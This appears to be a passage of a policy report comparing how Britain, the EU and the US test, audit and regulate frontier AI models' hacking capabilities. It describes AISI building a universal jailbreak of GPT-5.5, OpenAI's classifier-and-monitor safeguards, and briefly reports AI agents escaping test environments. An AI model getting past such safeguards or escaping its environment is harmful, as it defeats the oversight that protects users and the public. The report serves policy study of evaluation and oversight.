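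Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

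OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to outside evaluators.

These schemes do little to protect a government's cyber tests, since OpenAI's assessors mostly study other risks. ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consultancy than to an audit. During the negotiations, developers discussed protecting their secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A government body such as AISI could ask for a similar separation between people who build its secret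 tasks and people who build tests for developers.

The companies still pay for some of this work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is funding Accenture directly, although the company said that pooled or government funding would be better. Non-profits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money instead, which favours groups with rich donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A single company could then no longer cut off an evaluator that criticised it, but the industry as a whole might still be able to unless people outside it decided how to spend the money.

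## Who decides after a test

An evaluator can only report what it found, even if it has no conflicts of interest and full access to the model. Someone else must decide whether to fix the model, delay it or limit who can use it. In Britain, the developer usually decides. The European Union has given a regulator power over the decision, while the United States relies on voluntary promises and pressure from the White House.

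### Measuring, checking, vouching and compelling

An evaluation measures what a model does under stated conditions. When AISI reports that a model completed a cyber range in three of ten attempts, the result doesn't establish whether three is too many.

An audit checks a product or company against an existing rule, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own safety policy. The auditor usually needs internal records as well as the product. AISI could not currently audit a developer fully because its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their best models, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express.

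A certifier vouches for a product to people who have not seen the evidence. If tests miss a danger, an evaluator can point to the limits of the tests, but a certifier has told the public that people can rely on the product.

Regulation means compelling. A regulator can use other people's evaluations, audits or certificates when it orders a change or punishes a refusal.

Suppose a tester gets past a model's safeguards three days before launch. An evaluator reports the problem to the developer. An auditor checks whether the developer's policy required a repair before launch, and records a breach if it did. A certifier withholds its certificate. Of these four, only a regulator with the right powers can stop the launch.

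### Why AISI does not certify models

In its 2024 essay, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for evaluations to give confident assurances that a system was safe. It said it was still far from being able to claim that it had found the most a determined attacker could get from a model. It added that testing a model alone will miss risks that depend on things outside the model.

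A model may fail a cyber test only because it had a small token budget or a poor scaffold. This makes it much easier for AISI to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe, as a safety certificate would require.

AISI has given no public sign of changing its position. The UK government's December 2025 factsheet says its findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI as a security research body in November 2026. The accreditation they propose for testing firms would not certify any model. In September 2026 Andy Burnham promoted AISI at the United Nations as a leader in AI regulation and safety, Business Standard reported, but this gave it no new powers in the UK.

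In 2024, AISI planned to bring its evaluations closer to audits by defining capability thresholds, deciding in advance which test results would count as crossing each one, and linking the thresholds to action by the developer. Since then, it has published its cyber results as success rates, steps completed and time horizons, without stating a level at which somebody has to act.

### A repair that AISI could not confirm

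The developer is the first to use a British test result. For the launch of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests that the model was supposed to refuse. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every request, even when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. OpenAI reported the jailbreak in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release.

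Besides training the model to refuse, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model to read them and block high-risk answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts. After AISI's test, OpenAI made several updates to this system but did not specify which layers it changed.

AISI could not check whether the final, repaired safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI also ran testing campaigns with other outside testers, and it says the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak verified in those campaigns. This is some evidence that the safeguards improved, but it is unclear whether those jailbreaks included AISI's attack.

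For a full check, AISI would have needed to rerun its old jailbreak, which should be quick, and then search for a new one and record how long that took. The search would have been necessary because a developer can block one attack without fixing the weakness behind it. If finding a new jailbreak had taken sixty hours instead of the original six, the repair would have made an attacker's work much harder, but if it had still taken six, the update would have done little beyond stopping the attack OpenAI already knew about.

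GPT-5.5 may not be typical. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and AISI may have confirmed that many were fixed. OpenAI was open about the failed check. Still, no British rule required OpenAI to send AISI a corrected version or wait for its answer before launching.

### From the NCSC to the sector regulators

AISI also shares its findings with the NCSC and other national security partners. They can use a result without the developer's help, for example by looking for the same weaknesses in government systems or by warning companies, as ministers did about Mythos.

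Security agencies cannot always tell the developer what they know. A detailed account of how a model might attack a power station could help the developer block requests for help with such an attack, but it could also reveal what the government knows about the station's weaknesses. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was still working out how to disclose such findings.

Sector regulators focus on how organisations use AI, which works well when the danger comes from a bank's or hospital's own system. A high cyber score is mostly evidence of a different danger, that an attacker could use the model against the bank. A financial regulator can make the bank improve its defences, but it has no authority over the attacker and no obvious way to make the developer improve the model.

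DSIT has paid for some work meant for regulators. Under a £348,959 contract that ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026, RAND Europe was to develop methods for identifying and monitoring risks from the use of advanced AI in critical national infrastructure (Contracts Finder, 2026). According to the contract notice, the work should help government departments, "key regulators" and others prepare.

This contract fits the British approach because it concerns AI that infrastructure operators build into their own systems. It does not fund a new test of whether a model can hack those systems. The notice does not name the regulators or specify what they should do with a warning. It is unclear whether any regulator has used RAND's methods.

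### OpenAI's own thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links a model's capabilities to the protections it needs. Its levels for cyber capabilities include High and Critical. One sign of a Critical model is that it can invent and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. The model passed 14 of 15 scenarios on the company's own cyber ranges, though one success in 16 trials was enough for a pass. OpenAI also had it look for flaws in widely used software, including browsers. GPT-5.5 searched for days and found credible weaknesses, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI treated this result as evidence against a Critical rating.

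The system card also includes three sets of outside results:

- AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks from inside.
- CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand, although it beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's hacking puzzles and a test of finding vulnerabilities.
- Irregular thought the model would help novices and moderately skilled attackers significantly, but saw limits in its operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

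All three are compatible with a High rating, but none of these organisations set it. The reasons OpenAI gave for ruling out a Critical rating rest mainly on its own tests. An internal advisory group then decided that the safeguards were good enough.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was treating GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the next cyber threshold, Critical. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

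Outside results may have contributed to this designation, since AISI had tested Astra before release and Irregular had assessed it with OpenAI, but it is unclear how much. Irregular recorded no success against fully hardened targets, so its findings alone would not have required a Critical designation. Astra's perfect record on AISI's Zero Energy range fits the designation better, but AISI did not publish that result until December.

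OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though a lower rating would have been more convenient. It also judged, under rules it had written itself, that its protections made the model safe enough to release. A company that writes its own rules can be strict with one model and relax the rules for the next.

OpenAI's board could have overruled its management, but neither AISI nor CAISI could have. The US Commerce Department could probably have kept Astra from foreign users, since it had imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's models in June. The European Commission had the clearest statutory power over a general-purpose model, but that power applied only within the EU, and the Commission had held it for only a month.

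### What Brussels can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. *Article 92* of the act allows it to evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious risks on a large scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex sets the procedures for using these powers.

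The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher limit applies, so the €15 million limit is relevant only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

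The Commission soon used its power to demand information. On 29 August the AI Office sent binding requests to developers, whom it did not name. The requests covered the safety and security of their models, how they monitor models on the market, and their use of independent external evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a misleading or incomplete answer can lead to a fine, and that the AI Office can run its own evaluation if the answers are not enough.

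In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but in early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. No public record shows that the AI Office has evaluated a model's cyber capabilities under Article 92.

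The reach of the AI Act is also in dispute. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts some research.

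Under the official's reading, the AI Office would have more power after an accident than before one. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to apply the rules during testing. The two might be compatible if the Commission can examine a finished model just before it goes on sale, but nobody has tested this in court.

The AI Office is also short of staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does no enforcement. The August questions about external evaluations suggest that the AI Office may rely partly on tests that developers have already arranged.

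In May 2025 the European Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical support in assessing systemic risks, and one of the six parts covered cybersecurity (MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025)). It is unclear who won the cybersecurity part or whether the winner has built any tests.

### American reviews and promises

CAISI tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. For GPT-5.5, it received a version close to the one OpenAI planned to launch and another that refused fewer cyber requests. OpenAI included CAISI's results in its system card, much as it did AISI's, but CAISI could not make the company act on them.

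In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the government had not published the framework. Outsiders therefore could not check which models it covered or what was supposed to happen after a worrying result.

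The dispute over AISI's access gave one indication of how the White House uses test results. According to Mint, a senior official said the White House wanted to review models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. Testing for this purpose gives the government time to repair its own networks and does not require the developer to change the model.

Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that officials at CAISI, by then called CAISSI, were later asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians might alter or withhold findings to suit the industry. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, which makes it difficult to check.

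On 16 October, the centre, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says they include using independent external auditors and assessing risks before a training run or evaluation. A company should start or resume only when its leadership is satisfied, so the company again makes the decision itself.

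Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies promised internal controls and outside checks. Officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in December to agree on deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to put minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

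The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, but an audit needs a rule to check against. This order may help if the auditors advise on the standards, though they would then be checking rules they had helped write. The companies choose the auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, a bad audit carries no legal penalty under it.

States could make such audits compulsory. Illinois SB 315 deals with independent audits of AI developers. A company could not drop a legal duty when an audit became inconvenient, as it could with the accord. But a compulsory audit might not include a cyber test. If a law requires an auditor only to check that a developer followed its own safety policy, a developer with a weak policy can pass, and the auditor may never run the model on a hacking task.

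### Britain, the EU and the United States compared

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the tests | AISI and paid suppliers | Unclear for cyber; the Commission sought outside help in 2025 | CAISI, which also uses public tests and has looked for contractors |
| Who runs them | AISI, on models that developers share or anyone can download | The AI Office or experts it appoints, though no cyber evaluation is publicly known | CAISI, on the same voluntary basis for unreleased models |
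| Who sees the results | The developer, the NCSC and other security partners; the public sees some | The AI Office, which can demand developers' own results too | The developer and the federal government; CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments |
| Who can act | The developer; ministers can press it, and sector regulators can act on the organisations they supervise | The Commission, through fines and limits on market access, as well as the developer | The developer; the Commerce Department has used export controls, and states can pass their own laws |

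The EU has the most legal power but has done the least public testing. Britain has published much more about what models can do, but must persuade companies to respond. The American government has acted forcefully, but its decision on Anthropic's models in June did not follow a published test or threshold.

### One body or two

A government could give AISI the power to fine developers and delay launches, so that the people who read the transcripts would also make the decision. A separate regulator could easily misread a cyber score, since so much depends on the test conditions. It would also compete with AISI for scarce skilled staff. A single body could act within days if it found a serious problem just before a launch.

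The main drawback of using test findings as evidence for fines is that developers might share and publish less. They now give AISI versions of their models with the safeguards off, and OpenAI published that AISI had beaten its protections in six hours. The EU's binding requests carry the threat of a fine, so developers will probably have lawyers check each answer. This makes the answers more careful, but perhaps less useful to an engineer trying to find a weakness.

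A body that both tested models and decided whether they could launch would also have to judge its own work. If it later learned that it had missed something in a model it had approved, it would have a reason to play down the mistake. AISI can more easily admit the limits of its tests because it has never promised that a model is safe.

Separating testing from enforcement helps only if there is a regulator to receive the results. Britain has an evaluator, AISI, but no regulator responsible for the models themselves. It could fill this gap without turning AISI into an enforcement agency by giving another body a narrow power to act on AISI's findings. In the GPT-5.5 case, that body would only have needed to require OpenAI to supply a correctly configured version and to wait a few days for the retest. The EU's law similarly allows independent experts to run a test and leave the Commission to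 decide how to respond.

The regulator would also need to know in advance which results call for action, and a simple numerical rule could work badly. Suppose the regulator had to step in whenever a model completed The Last Ones at least three times in ten. OpenAI's system card gave GPT-5.5's result as one in ten, while later reports gave two and then three, so only the last figure would have triggered action. Even without such changes, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would reach three successes in only about 32 per cent of ten-attempt tests. If any legitimate success required a closer look, that model would receive one about 89 per cent of the time. The regulator could then ask AISI for more attempts and a harder range before deciding whether to restrict the model.
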